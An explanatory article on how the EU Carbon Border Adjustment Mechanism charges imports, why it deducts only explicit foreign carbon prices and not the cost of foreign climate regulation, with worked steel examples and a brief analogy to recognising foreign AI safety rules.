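# Why the EU carbon border charge credits foreign carbon prices but not foreign climate regulation, and what this means for recognising foreign AI safety rules

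## How the EU charges imports for carbon

The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is a European Union charge on the greenhouse gases released in making certain imported goods, such as steel, cement and fertiliser. It has applied to imports since 1 January 2026. If the foreign producer has paid a carbon tax at home or bought permits in a carbon market, the importer can deduct that payment from the charge. The costs of complying with other kinds of climate policy can't be deducted. For example, two steel plants outside the EU might now emit the same amount per tonne of steel. If one pays a carbon tax, the importer of its steel gets a deduction. If the other pays no tax but was legally required to install cleaner equipment, the importer of its steel gets no deduction, even though the equipment may have cost more than the tax.

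### The carbon market behind the charge

The CBAM grew out of the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), a carbon market that has run since 2005. *Q&A* (Dwyer, 2026), an explainer for the climate news site Carbon Brief, describes how the market works. The EU caps total emissions from power generation, industry, aviation and some other sectors, and lowers the cap every year. Firms must hand over one allowance for each tonne they emit, measured in carbon dioxide equivalent, which puts different greenhouse gases on one scale. Because firms can trade allowances, each tonne has a market price, which rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021 to more than €80. The system covers about 40% of the EU's emissions.

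Firms buy around 57% of the allowances at auction. They get the other 43% free to limit carbon leakage, which happens when climate policy raises costs and production or sales move to places with weaker policy. If a German steelmaker emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel and pays €75 for each allowance, carbon adds €150 to the cost of a tonne of steel. A competitor in a country without a carbon price doesn't have this cost. If customers switch to the competitor, or the steelmaker moves its furnaces abroad, the EU loses the production and the emissions continue elsewhere. Free allowances remove most of the cost difference, and so most of the reason to move.

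Free allowances are an expensive remedy, though. Dwyer reports that the auctions raised about €43 billion in 2025, so at the same price the free allowances would have been worth very roughly €32 billion. A plant that receives them still has some reason to cut its emissions, since it can sell any it does not need. But the producer and its customers avoid most of the cost of carbon, so high-emission steel stays cheap compared with cleaner materials.

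In April 2023 the EU adopted laws that lower the cap faster and, between 2026 and 2034, phase out free allowances in the sectors the CBAM covers. *EU CBAM in 2025* (Kulesza, 2025), a briefing for the think tank ODI Europe, presents the border charge as the answer to the worries about leakage that followed. Free allowances address leakage by lowering EU producers' costs, while the CBAM does so by raising importers' costs. Keeping all the free allowances alongside the CBAM would protect EU producers twice, so the charge on imports rises only as the EU withdraws the allowances.

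EU institutions give the CBAM two purposes. The Council of the EU (2026), in *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, describes it as making non-EU producers face the same carbon costs as EU producers. The European Parliament, in *CBAM*, adds the aim of encouraging greater climate ambition in other countries. Kulesza divides this second aim into getting foreign producers to use cleaner technology and getting foreign governments to adopt carbon pricing.

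These purposes may call for different crediting rules. If the aim is equal payment per tonne, the EU should subtract what a producer has already paid, and a law about equipment is irrelevant. If the aim is instead to get other countries to cut emissions, it is less clear why a tax should earn credit and an equipment law should not.

### Which goods

The CBAM covers six groups of goods: cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. These are mostly basic materials whose production releases a lot of carbon per euro of value, and leakage is most likely for such goods. Kulesza cites an OECD estimate that the six groups made up 0.37% of world trade in goods and services in 2022, and estimates that they make up 3% to 5% of the EU's imports from outside the bloc.

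On 1 December 2026 the Council and the Parliament reached a provisional deal to add 417 "downstream" goods to the list, more than twice the 180 that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed a year earlier. These goods contain a lot of iron, steel or aluminium and have had only minor processing or assembly. According to Reuters, in *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026), the charge will apply to them from 1 January 2028, once both institutions have formally adopted the text.

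The extension is also meant to prevent leakage, this time one step further along the supply chain. A factory in the EU that turns steel into simple parts pays more for EU steel, because the steelmaker is losing its free allowances, and more for imported steel, because of the CBAM. A factory outside the EU can use steel that carries neither cost and ship the finished parts to the EU without a charge. In its proposal, as published by the Council of the EU, the Commission calls the two cost increases a "dual cost-push" and warns that the EU would end up exporting its emissions.

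### One shipment, step by step

Suppose an EU importer buys 1,000 tonnes of steel in the first quarter of 2026 from a plant abroad, and the plant emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel. (The shipment and the plant are invented; the certificate price below is real.)

Anyone who imports more than 50 tonnes a year of iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers and cement combined must first register as an "authorised CBAM declarant" and then file a declaration each year. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (2025) set this threshold when it simplified the original 2023 law. The Commission estimates that the threshold exempts about 90% of importers but keeps at least 99% of emissions within the charge, because a few large importers account for nearly all of them. The exemption does not apply to electricity or hydrogen.

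Next the importer establishes the embedded emissions, meaning the greenhouse gases released in making the good, in tonnes per tonne of product. There are two ways to do it:

- The importer can declare actual emissions, using the plant's own data, which an accredited verifier must check. For some steel and aluminium products, most of the total comes from the input materials and very little from the finishing work.
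- The importer can use a default value, a figure the Commission sets for each product and country. If there is no reliable data for a country, the Commission takes the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions for that product.

Default values save importers trouble but usually cost them more. *EU CBAM enters compliance phase and outlines path ahead*, from the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), a forum of governments that run or plan carbon markets, lists mark-ups on most default values of 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. The mark-up for fertilisers is only 1% a year. The mark-ups are meant to push importers towards real data, which also lowers the charge on goods from a cleaner plant, whatever made it cleaner. In the example, the importer has verified data, so the shipment's total is 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

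The importer then buys certificates, one for each tonne. The Commission sets their price at the weighted average auction price of EU ETS allowances, calculated quarterly for 2026 and weekly from 2027. The price was €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026 (European Commission, *Price of CBAM certificates*) and €82.32 for the third, according to a Turkish environmental news site (Crane 2026, *SKDM sertifika fiyatı 82,32 euro*). At the first-quarter price, the certificates for this shipment would cost €150,720 before any deduction.

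No importer has bought a certificate yet. Sales for 2026 imports open on 1 February 2027, according to the Commission timetable summarised in Silva (2026), *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*, for the steel distributors' association EUROMETAL. Importers will later have to hold, at the end of each quarter, certificates for at least half of the emissions in the goods they have imported since January, after an adjustment for free allowances.

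If the plant paid its own government a carbon tax of €20 per tonne, or €40,000 for this steel, the importer can claim that amount to reduce the number of certificates due. At €75.36 each, €40,000 is worth about 531 certificates, so the importer surrenders about 1,469 instead of 2,000. The deadline for surrendering certificates for 2026 imports is 30 September 2027. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reported the detailed rules for claiming only in November 2026.

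In money, the whole calculation is:

**charge = (embedded emissions × certificate price) − carbon price effectively paid abroad**

Here "embedded emissions" means the shipment's total emissions, and the last term is an amount in euros. "Effectively paid" means what the producer paid for its emissions after free allowances, rebates and other compensation. If the plant's government had refunded half of the tax, the importer could deduct only €20,000.

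The charge is therefore €110,720 for the taxed plant (€150,720 minus €40,000) and the full €150,720 for the plant with the compulsory equipment and no tax. Including the tax, the carbon payments on each shipment total €150,720, the same as an EU steelmaker with equal emissions would pay without free allowances. The calculation leaves out the cost of the second plant's equipment, which is what critics of the rule object to.

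### Why the first bills will be smaller

The example assumes a full phase-in, which is years away. As long as EU producers get free allowances, an importer's obligation falls by the number an EU producer would receive for making the same goods, according to *How will free allocation be accounted for*, from the Vietnamese trade-information service WTO Center. The Commission calculates this reduction from benchmarks, which are reference levels of emissions per tonne of product.

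Suppose the benchmark for this steel were 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The EU cuts free allowances in the CBAM sectors by only 2.5% in 2026, so an EU producer would still get about 1.46 free allowances for each tonne of steel. The importer would owe certificates on the remaining 0.54 tonnes or so. Before any deduction, the bill would be about €40,500 instead of €150,720. If the plant emitted exactly the benchmark amount, the importer would pay for only 2.5% of the plant's emissions.

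Under current law the reduction ends in 2034, but it may last longer. In July 2026 the Commission proposed restoring 15% of the withdrawn free allowances from 2028 and extending the phase-out to 2038, which would also slow the rise of the charge on imports. ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) gives the end of March 2027 as the target for an agreement. The phase-in affects how much an importer owes in a given year but not which foreign policies earn a deduction, so the worked examples below assume that the charge applies in full.

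### Three kinds of climate policy

The crediting rule depends on a distinction between three ways a government can act on emissions.

An **explicit carbon price** is a payment set directly on emissions, either through a carbon tax, such as the €20 tax in the example, or through emissions trading.

An **indirect carbon price** is a tax or subsidy that changes fuel prices but is not based on emissions. The usual example is an excise duty on diesel. It makes burning diesel, and therefore emitting carbon, more expensive, but the government charges it by the litre, often to raise revenue or pay for roads.

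A **non-price policy** sets requirements without charging for emissions. Examples include a performance standard that limits emissions per tonne of steel and the equipment law that the second plant must follow.

Only an explicit carbon price reduces the charge, regardless of how strict a country's other climate rules are. A tax of €2 per tonne reduces it by €2 per tonne, while a standard that costs a plant €60 for every tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids does not reduce it at all. Kulesza reports that some countries call this discriminatory because it leaves no room for different approaches to cutting emissions. When that briefing appeared in June 2025, few countries had a carbon price, and those prices were on average far below the EU's. For most exporters, then, the deduction was worth little or nothing, however much climate regulation they had at home.

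### The same choice for AI

Countries that restrict market access to protect their AI safety rules would face a similar decision. Suppose a group of them requires developers to test the most capable AI models for severe risks before release, and bars models from countries without such rules, so that developers gain nothing by moving away. Then a developer applies from a country that has its own AI safety regime, meaning binding rules and oversight to limit severe risks, but relies on licences and inspections instead of the group's tests. The group has to decide whether those rules count, and for how much. This parallel is an inference, since the EU designed the CBAM for goods like steel and cement, not AI. The EU's problem was also easier, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a plant emits it, and the EU can subtract the carbon price already paid abroad from the charge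 owed. AI safety has no such unit or price, so the group would need some other way to compare its rules with another country's.

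## Which foreign climate policies earn a deduction

Two legal texts determine which payments an importer can deduct. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023) created the CBAM. Its Article 3(29) defines a carbon price, and its Article 9 sets the conditions for deducting one. The Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2498 sets out how Article 9 works in practice. The Commission published it on 16 November 2026, according to *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin. An implementing regulation can add detail to a law but can't amend it, so any payment that earns a deduction has to fit the 2023 definition.

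### The definition, clause by clause

Article 3(29) is one sentence long, and most of its clauses exclude something.

- A carbon price is a "monetary amount paid". If a law forces a plant to produce less, the lost sales are a real cost, but the plant has not made a payment.
- The producer pays it "in a third country", meaning outside the EU's customs territory. Article 9 has the same wording, so the payment need not come from the country that ships the finished good. If one country taxes the emissions from making a steel slab, and a plant in a second country rolls the slab into sheet, the tax on the slab can still count.
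- The payment falls "under a carbon emissions reduction scheme". A general tax on company profits would fail here, however much a steelmaker paid.
- It takes the form of "a tax, levy or fee" or of "emission allowances" in an emissions trading system. This clause shuts out the plant with the compulsory equipment, because a machine is neither a tax nor an allowance.
- The amount is "calculated on greenhouse gases". An excise duty charged by the litre fails this test. A carbon tax that the government collects on fuel would seem to pass if its rate follows the carbon content of each fuel, because the clause concerns how the government works out the amount and not where it collects the money.
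- The gases are those "released during the production of goods". A carbon tax on the lorries that take the steel to port does not count.

For steel, the charge covers only direct emissions, which come from the production process, and leaves out emissions from generating the electricity that the plant buys. If a power station pays a carbon tax and passes it on in its prices, a steel plant that buys its electricity bears part of the tax. The importer can't deduct that part, because the charge doesn't cover the power station's emissions.

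The definition sets no minimum carbon price. A price can count whether or not it has reduced emissions, and regardless of what else the country does about them. Exporters from a country with a token carbon tax and rising emissions can therefore still get a small deduction.

### Which schemes qualify

According to Haas, the implementing regulation accepts carbon taxes, levies and fees, and payments under mandatory emissions trading or "baseline-and-credit" systems, in which a plant pays only for emissions above a set level. The scheme must be binding on producers. A steelmaker's purchase of offsets to advertise carbon-neutral steel does not earn a deduction, nor does an internal carbon price that it uses to plan investments.

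The scheme must also apply to goods sold at home and exports alike. Otherwise, a government could tax only the steel that goes to the EU. The importer would deduct that tax from the EU charge, so the total payment on each tonne would stay the same, but the money would go to the exporting country's treasury instead of the EU's. Plants that sell at home would have no new reason to cut their emissions.

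According to Haas, the regulation names schemes in China, India, South Korea, Türkiye, the UK and several other countries. Payments under a listed scheme can count towards a deduction, but the importer must still show how much the plant paid.

Between October 2023 and December 2025, importers had to report the carbon prices paid on their goods but did not yet owe a charge. The Commission drew on those reports and on comments from the foreign authorities that run the carbon pricing schemes when it wrote the rules, according to Fastmarkets' *EU draft lays down rules on how prices paid abroad affect CBAM*, a trade-press report on the draft regulation.

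### Free allowances and other compensation

Under Article 9, only a carbon price "effectively paid" counts. Besides free allowances and refunds, Haas lists exemptions and reduced tax rates among the compensation that the importer must subtract. Article 9 refers to compensation "available in that country", which suggests that the importer must subtract a refund even if the producer never claims it.

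Free allowances can make the difference between a large deduction and almost none. Suppose a plant emits 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, in a country where emission allowances cost €10. The government gives the plant 90% of its allowances free. For each tonne of steel, then:

- The plant needs 2.0 allowances, gets 1.8 free and buys 0.2.
- It pays 0.2 × €10 = €2.
- At a certificate price of €75.36, the charge before the deduction is 2.0 × €75.36 = €150.72.
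- The charge after the deduction is €148.72.

If the plant had bought all its allowances, it would have paid €20, and the charge would have fallen to €130.72. The country's carbon price is €10 per tonne in both cases, but the free allowances reduced the plant's average payment to €1 per tonne.

An economist could object that this understates the policy's effect. As long as the number of free allowances doesn't depend on the plant's current emissions, the plant gains €10 from every tonne it cuts, because it can buy one allowance fewer or sell one it doesn't need. It therefore has as strong an incentive to cut the next tonne as if it had paid for every allowance. The deduction ignores that incentive because it depends only on what the plant pays.

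If the CBAM is meant to equalise payments per tonne, €2 is still the right deduction. But the rule only weakly encourages climate policy abroad, because it gives little credit to a carbon market that may be changing how plants operate.

For Chinese exporters, the treatment of free allowances may matter more than their country's place on the list. According to Caixin, only the cost of allowances that a company has bought counts towards the deduction. A Chinese plant that gets all its allowances free therefore has no deduction to pass on to its EU customers, even though it is part of a recognised carbon market.

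### Proving the payment

The importer claims the deduction, but the producer has most of the evidence. The European Parliament and Council regulation requires the importer to keep proof of payment and details of any rebates, including references to the foreign law that provides them. Someone independent of both the importer and the foreign government must certify the documents, so a letter from the foreign tax office would not be enough. The importer must keep the records for four years after the year in which the declaration was due.

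Haas reports that the implementing regulation also requires the plant's operator to fill in the Commission's electronic template and attach emissions verification documents, payment records, allowance transactions and information on compensation. The certifier then checks whether the operator paid the declared costs and calculated them correctly. The check must give "reasonable assurance", an auditing term for high but not absolute confidence.

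An operator with several EU customers can register its plant with the Commission for five years at a time, upload the evidence to the CBAM registry once and share it with all the importers it supplies. But an importer can't use this route if its supplier won't disclose its records.

### When the importer uses a default carbon price

Article 9 also provides a simpler route, which needs no certificate of payment. The Commission may publish a yearly "default carbon price" for a country that has carbon pricing rules, and an importer can claim this figure instead of what the plant paid. A default carbon price is different from a default value, which is an estimate of a good's emissions. The options open to the importer depend on how it has declared those emissions:

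| How the importer declares emissions | Carbon price it can deduct |
|---|---|
| Actual emissions, checked by a verifier | The certified price that the plant paid, or the default carbon price |
| Default value | The default carbon price only |

Suppose a steel plant emits 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and paid a full €10 for each tonne emitted. Most plants in its country get free allowances, and the Commission has set the default carbon price there at €1. An importer with verified emissions data can deduct €20 per tonne of steel if it also has the payment certified. An importer that relies on default emissions values can deduct only €1 per tonne of emissions, even with receipts for the full €10. That importer has probably also declared more emissions than the plant produced, because default values include a mark-up.

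The law allows but does not require the Commission to publish default carbon prices from 2027. The Commission must use the best available data and subtract rebates, and it may set the figure "on a conservative basis", which presumably means low when the data are poor. If a country has no default carbon price, importers that use default values for goods from that country can't deduct anything.

### Turning the payment into certificates

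Haas reports that euros are converted into certificates at the whole year's average certificate price. In 2026 the certificate price differs from quarter to quarter, so a euro paid abroad does not save exactly one euro at the EU border.

In the earlier example, the producer of 1,000 tonnes of steel paid €40,000 in carbon tax. The certificate price for the fourth quarter of 2026 is not yet known, so this example assumes an average of €79 for the year. The tax payment would then be worth about 506 certificates. This would save the importer about €38,200 on steel imported in the first quarter, when certificates cost €75.36, and about €41,700 on steel imported in the third quarter, when they cost €82.32. The other examples here ignore this difference and use €75.36 throughout.

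Exchange rates can also reduce the deduction. The importer must convert foreign payments into euros at the Commission's average rate for the year. If a producer pays its carbon tax in January and its currency then loses value, the deduction will be smaller than the tax cost in euros when the producer paid it.

### A standard with trading and a standard without

India's Carbon Credit Trading Scheme has features of both a carbon price and a performance standard. The Indian government sets each covered plant a target for emissions per tonne of product. Plants that beat their target receive certificates, each representing one tonne of emissions, and plants that miss it have to buy certificates to cover the gap. This makes it a baseline-and-credit system, with the target as the baseline.

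Before the Commission adopted its list, it was unclear whether such payments would count. Shukla and Shandilya (2026), in *Carbon Credits, Not Carbon Prices*, a July article for the Indian legal news site LiveLaw, argued that the scheme might not satisfy Article 9. The wording of the 2023 law partly supports this doubt. It refers to "emission allowances", which normally means permits to emit, whereas an Indian certificate records that some other plant has emitted less than its target. However, the implementing regulation explicitly accepts baseline-and-credit systems and lists India, so the Commission evidently reads the term broadly enough to cover these certificates.

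Two hypothetical countries illustrate the effect of that reading. Both set a limit of 1.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and each has a plant that emits 2.0 tonnes.

In the first country, plants can trade certificates. The plant buys certificates for the extra 0.2 tonnes at €10 each, or €2 per tonne of steel. The charge falls from €150.72 to €148.72, as it did for the plant with 90% free allowances. The result is the same because a target of 1.8 tonnes affects this plant's costs in the same way as 1.8 free allowances.

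The second country has no certificates, so the plant installs equipment that cuts its emissions to 1.8 tonnes. Suppose this also costs €2 per tonne of steel. The importer can't deduct any of this cost. The charge falls because the plant now emits less, but it would have fallen by the same amount if the plant had cut its emissions for some other reason.

So the same limit, at the same cost to the plant, earns a deduction in only one of the two countries. Even under the tradable standard, the importer has a payment to deduct only if the plant missed its target. A plant that meets the target exactly pays nothing, and one that beats it has certificates to sell.

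A government that already has a performance standard can therefore make it earn a deduction by letting plants trade their over- and underperformance. But a plant pays only for the emissions above its target, so the deduction will be a small part of the border charge unless the target is very strict or certificates are expensive.

### International carbon credits

Some carbon-pricing laws let a company meet part of its obligation with credits from projects abroad. A firm in Singapore, for example, can use these credits to cover up to 5% of its taxable emissions. Such a project might plant trees or replace a coal-fired boiler, and each credit represents one tonne of emissions avoided or removed. Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, sets rules for trading these reductions between countries.

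The Commission's draft implementing regulation would have let international carbon credits count towards the deduction, within limits. The lawyers' briefing *European Commission Publishes Draft Implementing Rules on CBAM Carbon Price Deductions* (Bledsoe, Brisson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission published the draft on 13 May 2026 for a four-week consultation and that it contained rules for "eligible international carbon credits". Fastmarkets reported a 10% cap on credits under Article 6.

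The argument for counting international credits is that the company has spent money to meet a binding obligation, much as it would by buying an allowance. But the 2023 definition mentions taxes, levies, fees and allowances, and an international credit is not obviously any of these. EU producers also can't use international credits in the EU ETS, so accepting them from foreign producers would give those producers an option their EU competitors lack.

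The effect of recognising carbon credits depends on how the deduction is calculated. If a plant pays €5 for a credit and the importer can deduct only €5, the plant and the importer together still pay €75.36 on that tonne, so the EU producer is at little disadvantage. If the credit instead removed a whole tonne of emissions from the declaration, a €5 purchase would save the importer €75.36.

Haas's summary of the adopted regulation does not mention international credits, so the draft alone doesn't establish that the 10% cap is current law. The table below leaves open whether it applies.

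| Policy or payment abroad | Deduction? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | Yes | It is a tax calculated on emissions. Refunds and reduced rates lower the deduction. |
| Emissions trading with free allowances | In part | Only the allowances that the plant paid for count. |
| Fuel excise duty | No | The government calculates it on the quantity of fuel. |
| Performance standard without trading | No | The plant pays for equipment, which is neither a tax nor an allowance. |
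| Performance standard with tradable certificates | In part | Certificates that the plant had to buy count. |
| Coal phase-out | No | It imposes costs but no payment on emissions. |
| Voluntary payment | No | The producer has no binding obligation to pay. |
| International carbon credit used for compliance | Unclear | The May 2026 draft accepted some credits under a 10% cap. Haas does not mention them in the adopted rules. |

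### Countries outside the charge

Goods from Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland are exempt from the CBAM, so their importers don't need to show what carbon price the producer paid. Under Article 2 of the 2023 law, a country qualifies for this exemption only if the EU ETS applies there or an agreement with the EU fully links its own emissions trading system to the EU ETS. Its producers must also actually pay the carbon price on the emissions in their goods, without more generous rebates than the EU ETS allows. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway take part in the EU ETS, and Switzerland has linked its system to it.

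This exemption depends on a country's whole carbon market, whereas a deduction under Article 9 depends on what a particular plant has paid. Both require an explicit carbon price. The law also lets the EU negotiate agreements on how Article 9 applies to a particular country, but only to take account of that country's "carbon pricing mechanisms", so these agreements cannot credit a performance standard or a coal phase-out.

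The UK is not currently exempt, so importers of UK goods have to claim deductions for payments under the UK's emissions trading system. In May 2025 the UK and the EU agreed to work towards linking their carbon markets, and a full link would meet the first of the two conditions. The UK's own border charge is due to start in 2027 and, like the CBAM, will credit only explicit carbon prices.

The EU does consider other countries' regulation in one part of the CBAM, the rules for electricity. Some neighbouring countries trade power through a market integrated with the EU's, which can make it technically impossible to apply the charge to their electricity exports. The European Parliament and Council allow the Commission to exempt electricity from such a country if the country meets a long list of conditions. It must have agreed to apply EU electricity law, including the rules on renewable energy,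 and written a commitment to climate neutrality by 2050 into its own law. It must also show substantial progress in aligning its climate legislation with the EU's.

A country can lose this exemption if, for example, it gives public support to new power plants that emit more than 550 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The Commission compares the country's laws and conduct with a list of requirements, many of them taken from EU law, without converting any regulation into euros per tonne. The exemption is all or nothing. Regulation still cannot replace a carbon price, because the country must also have an emissions trading system for electricity by 2030, with a price equivalent to that of the EU ETS.

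## Why the EU does not convert regulation into a carbon price

The EU credits only carbon prices partly because the CBAM aims for equal payment per tonne. *Accounting for Carbon Pricing in Third Countries* (Boute, 2024) makes this link. On this reasoning, the cost of compulsory equipment is not a payment per tonne, so the EU has nothing to subtract.

The reasoning is fairly even-handed. EU steelmakers also bear the cost of energy taxes and environmental standards, and the EU doesn't add those costs to the charge on imports. If it deducted the cost of foreign standards, it would credit importers for a kind of cost it doesn't charge them for.

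But equal payment per tonne is not quite the same as preventing leakage, because a company deciding where to build a furnace looks at all its costs, and €60 spent on compulsory equipment matters as much as €60 of tax. So the EU also needed a practical reason not to credit spending on equipment. In the impact assessment for its 2021 proposal, the Commission cited "conceptual difficulties in determining the equivalence between carbon pricing and non-price regulatory measures".

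Andrei Marcu, Michael Mehling and Aaron Cosbey, three specialists in climate and trade policy, made a similar argument in a 2020 paper that Boute quotes. To credit a coal phase-out or a performance standard, EU officials would have to track such policies in every trading partner and work out what each one costs per tonne. The three concluded that crediting only carbon prices would be simpler to administer. Marcu and other colleagues defended the final wording of Article 9 for much the same reasons in 2023.

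Converting regulation into a carbon price could also lead to disputes. Dominioni and Esty, two law professors, warn in *Designing Effective Border Carbon Adjustment Mechanisms* (2023) that the estimates would contain many hidden assumptions, which exporters could contest. Defenders of the EU's rule also argue that crediting a standard could reward the same emissions cut twice, and that crediting only carbon prices encourages other countries to adopt them.

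### One standard, three carbon prices

A small example shows what the conceptual difficulty is. Suppose a performance standard forces a steel plant to install equipment that costs €60 per tonne of steel. The plant's emissions fall from 2.0 to 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. An EU official has to express the standard as a carbon price. There are at least three ways to do it:

| Calculation | Carbon price | What the figure measures |
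|---|---|---|
| €60 ÷ 0.5 tonnes avoided | €120 | The cost of avoiding a tonne, compared with the plant's old emissions |
| €60 ÷ 1.5 tonnes still emitted | €40 | The carbon tax that would have cost the plant the same amount |
| €60 ÷ 0.2 tonnes avoided | €300 | The cost of avoiding a tonne, if the plant would have reached 1.7 tonnes without the standard |

An official could defend €40 because the CBAM charges for the tonnes a plant emits. A tax of €40 per tonne on the remaining 1.5 tonnes would also have cost €60, so using this figure treats the standard the same as a tax.

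The argument for €120 is that a standard exists to cut emissions, and economists usually judge such a policy by its cost per tonne avoided. If this equipment were the only way to make the cut, the plant would not install it voluntarily until the carbon price reached about €120.

An official who prefers €300 can point out that the standard shouldn't get credit for cuts that would have happened anyway. Perhaps the plant was about to replace an old furnace. The figure of 1.7 tonnes is the baseline, meaning the emissions that would have occurred without the policy. (The calculation treats the whole €60 as an extra cost of the standard. If the plant would have spent €20 of it to reach 1.7 tonnes, the answer is €40 divided by 0.2, or €200.)

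The choice changes how much the importer pays. At a certificate price of €75.36, the charge on the remaining 1.5 tonnes of emissions is €113.04 per tonne of steel. A credit of €40 per tonne of emissions reduces it to €53.04. A credit of €120 or €300 eliminates it, because both exceed the certificate price.

Two of the methods also give larger credits to less effective standards, because the price per tonne is higher when a standard avoids fewer tonnes for the same cost. If the plant would have reached 1.6 tonnes without the standard, the price rises from €300 to €600. An exporter seeking a large credit would therefore want to show that its government's law had made almost no difference to emissions.

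Nobody can observe the baseline. Officials could estimate it from the plant's past emissions, from similar plants in other countries or from the company's old investment plans, but these sources might well give different answers. The foreign company would have most of the evidence and a stake in the result.

Even the €60 is less certain than a tax bill. Boute cites research on air-pollution rules, which found gaps in data on equipment costs and large differences between regulators' forecasts and companies' actual spending. Costs also vary from plant to plant. A modern plant that already emitted 1.5 tonnes would spend nothing to comply, so a national average of €60 would credit it for a cost it never had.

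### When several policies overlap

Few plants face only one climate policy. Suppose this plant's government also taxes coal and gives grants for new furnaces. Each of the three policies alone would have cut emissions by 0.3 tonnes per tonne of steel. Together they cut emissions by only 0.5 tonnes, because all three encourage some of the same changes. If the EU studied each policy separately and added up the results, it would credit 0.9 tonnes of cuts instead of 0.5.

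Officials could avoid this by estimating the effect of the whole package, but they would then have to decide which laws belong in it. In a 2022 report to the G7 that Boute cites, Nicholas Stern and Hans Peter Lankes note that many laws with other purposes also reduce greenhouse gases. For example, a limit on soot might force an old coal plant to close.

The list of laws would be very long if the EU counted every one that lowers emissions. The EU could count only laws with a stated climate purpose, but a government could then add that purpose to its limit on soot and ask for credit.

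### Attempts to put a price on regulation

Researchers have nevertheless produced figures that compare countries' climate policies in money per tonne. Agnolucci, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Total Carbon Pricing*, a World Bank working paper, propose one such measure and discuss several others. The main attempts differ in which policies they count:

| Measure | Policies counted | Main omissions |
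|---|---|---|
| Australian Productivity Commission comparison (2011) | Subsidies, quotas, taxes and trading schemes, mainly in electricity and road transport | Most policies in other sectors |
| Comprehensive carbon price (Carhart and colleagues, 2022) | Seven types of market-based policy, including support for renewable energy | Bans and other policies that don't work through a market |
| IMF carbon-price equivalent | Price and non-price policies | Any policy the model can't represent |
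| OECD effective carbon rate | Carbon taxes, emissions trading and fuel excise taxes | Standards and bans |
| World Bank total carbon price | The same, plus fuel subsidies and reduced value-added tax (VAT) on fuel | Standards, bans and electricity taxes |

The Productivity Commission, an Australian government advisory body, identified more than 1,000 climate policies in nine countries. For those it could quantify, it divided the estimated cost by the estimated emissions avoided, as in the €120 calculation. The cost per tonne varied widely between countries and between policies in the same country. The Commission concluded that such different measures could not be expressed as a single equivalent carbon price.

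A high cost per tonne avoided is also hard to interpret. Agnolucci and colleagues warn against reading it as a sign of ambition, because the policy may only be an expensive way to cut emissions. The policy may also have another purpose: support for electric cars can cost several hundred dollars per tonne avoided and still be worthwhile if it helps make a new technology cheaper. A border credit based on cost per tonne would not distinguish this kind of support from a wasteful policy.

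Carhart and colleagues calculate a carbon price as a weighted average of the incentives that different policies create. They include feed-in tariffs, which guarantee producers of renewable electricity a price for their power, and quotas that require suppliers to buy some renewable electricity. Agnolucci and colleagues object that these policies make clean energy more attractive but don't charge polluters or distinguish between more and less polluting sources. The measure is a poor basis for a credit on steel because a country with generous payments for wind power would get a higher carbon price even if its steel plants paid nothing for their emissions.

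The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates how far a country's policies reduce emissions and then calculates the carbon price that would achieve the same reduction, rather than adding up costs. This method includes standards in the comparison, but the calculated price can be far from what a producer paid.

Suppose the steel plant could have made the same half-tonne cut with a cleaner fuel, at €50 per tonne avoided, but the law required the more expensive equipment. A carbon price of €50 would have been enough to produce the cut, so the IMF's approach gives €50. If the EU credited that amount on the 1.5 tonnes still emitted, the importer could deduct €75 per tonne of steel for a standard that cost the plant €60.

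Agnolucci and colleagues describe the IMF figure as a measure of ambition. Such a measure is reasonable to use when governments are negotiating over who should do more, but it is less suitable for a charge meant to equalise payments. The figure still needs a baseline, because the model has to estimate what emissions would have been without the policies.

The most likely source of an agreed method is the Inclusive Forum on Carbon Mitigation Approaches (IFCMA), hosted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The forum has more than 60 members, which take part on an equal footing and decide by consensus (Dellink, 2026, *Better understanding the cross-border spillover effects of climate change mitigation*). It aims to improve understanding of different climate policies and their effects at home and abroad.

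The forum began by building a database of about 1,600 climate policy measures, including performance standards, according to Al-Bia Wal-Tanmia's *New Climate Policy Database maps mitigation policies across the 60 IFCMA countries* (2025). By December 2025, governments or the forum had validated the data for 38 of the 60 countries. This is the task that worried Marcu and his co-authors, and the result suggests that it is slow but not impossible.

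Estimating the policies' effects is a separate task. An OECD working paper, *Options for assessing and comparing climate change mitigation policies across countries*, suggests feeding results from detailed sector models into a model of the whole economy. The sector models can represent a standard for steel plants, and the economy-wide model reduces the risk of counting overlapping policies twice. The OECD's *Approaches to linking models to assess the impacts of climate change mitigation* sets out a plan for connecting the two.

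These models are meant to estimate changes in emissions. To calculate a border credit from them, someone would still have to decide how to convert tonnes avoided into euros per tonne, which again means choosing between €40, €120 and €300.

The forum's latest paper, the OECD's *Unpacking the economic drivers and dynamics of climate mitigation policy spillovers* (2026), appeared on 2 November. It simulates a carbon tax in 16,384 possible groups of regions. Cooperation greatly reduces leakage across the economy as a whole, even when the group covers a minority of global emissions, but heavy industry that competes internationally remains one of the main channels for leakage. The paper supports the EU's concern about leakage but doesn't help with converting regulation into a carbon price, because the policy it simulates already has a price.

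### Fuel taxes are easier to convert

A fuel tax doesn't raise most of these problems. If a government charges a duty of €25 per tonne of coal, and burning a tonne releases 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the duty equals €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The law sets the tax rate and the coal's chemistry determines how much carbon dioxide it releases, so the calculation needs no baseline.

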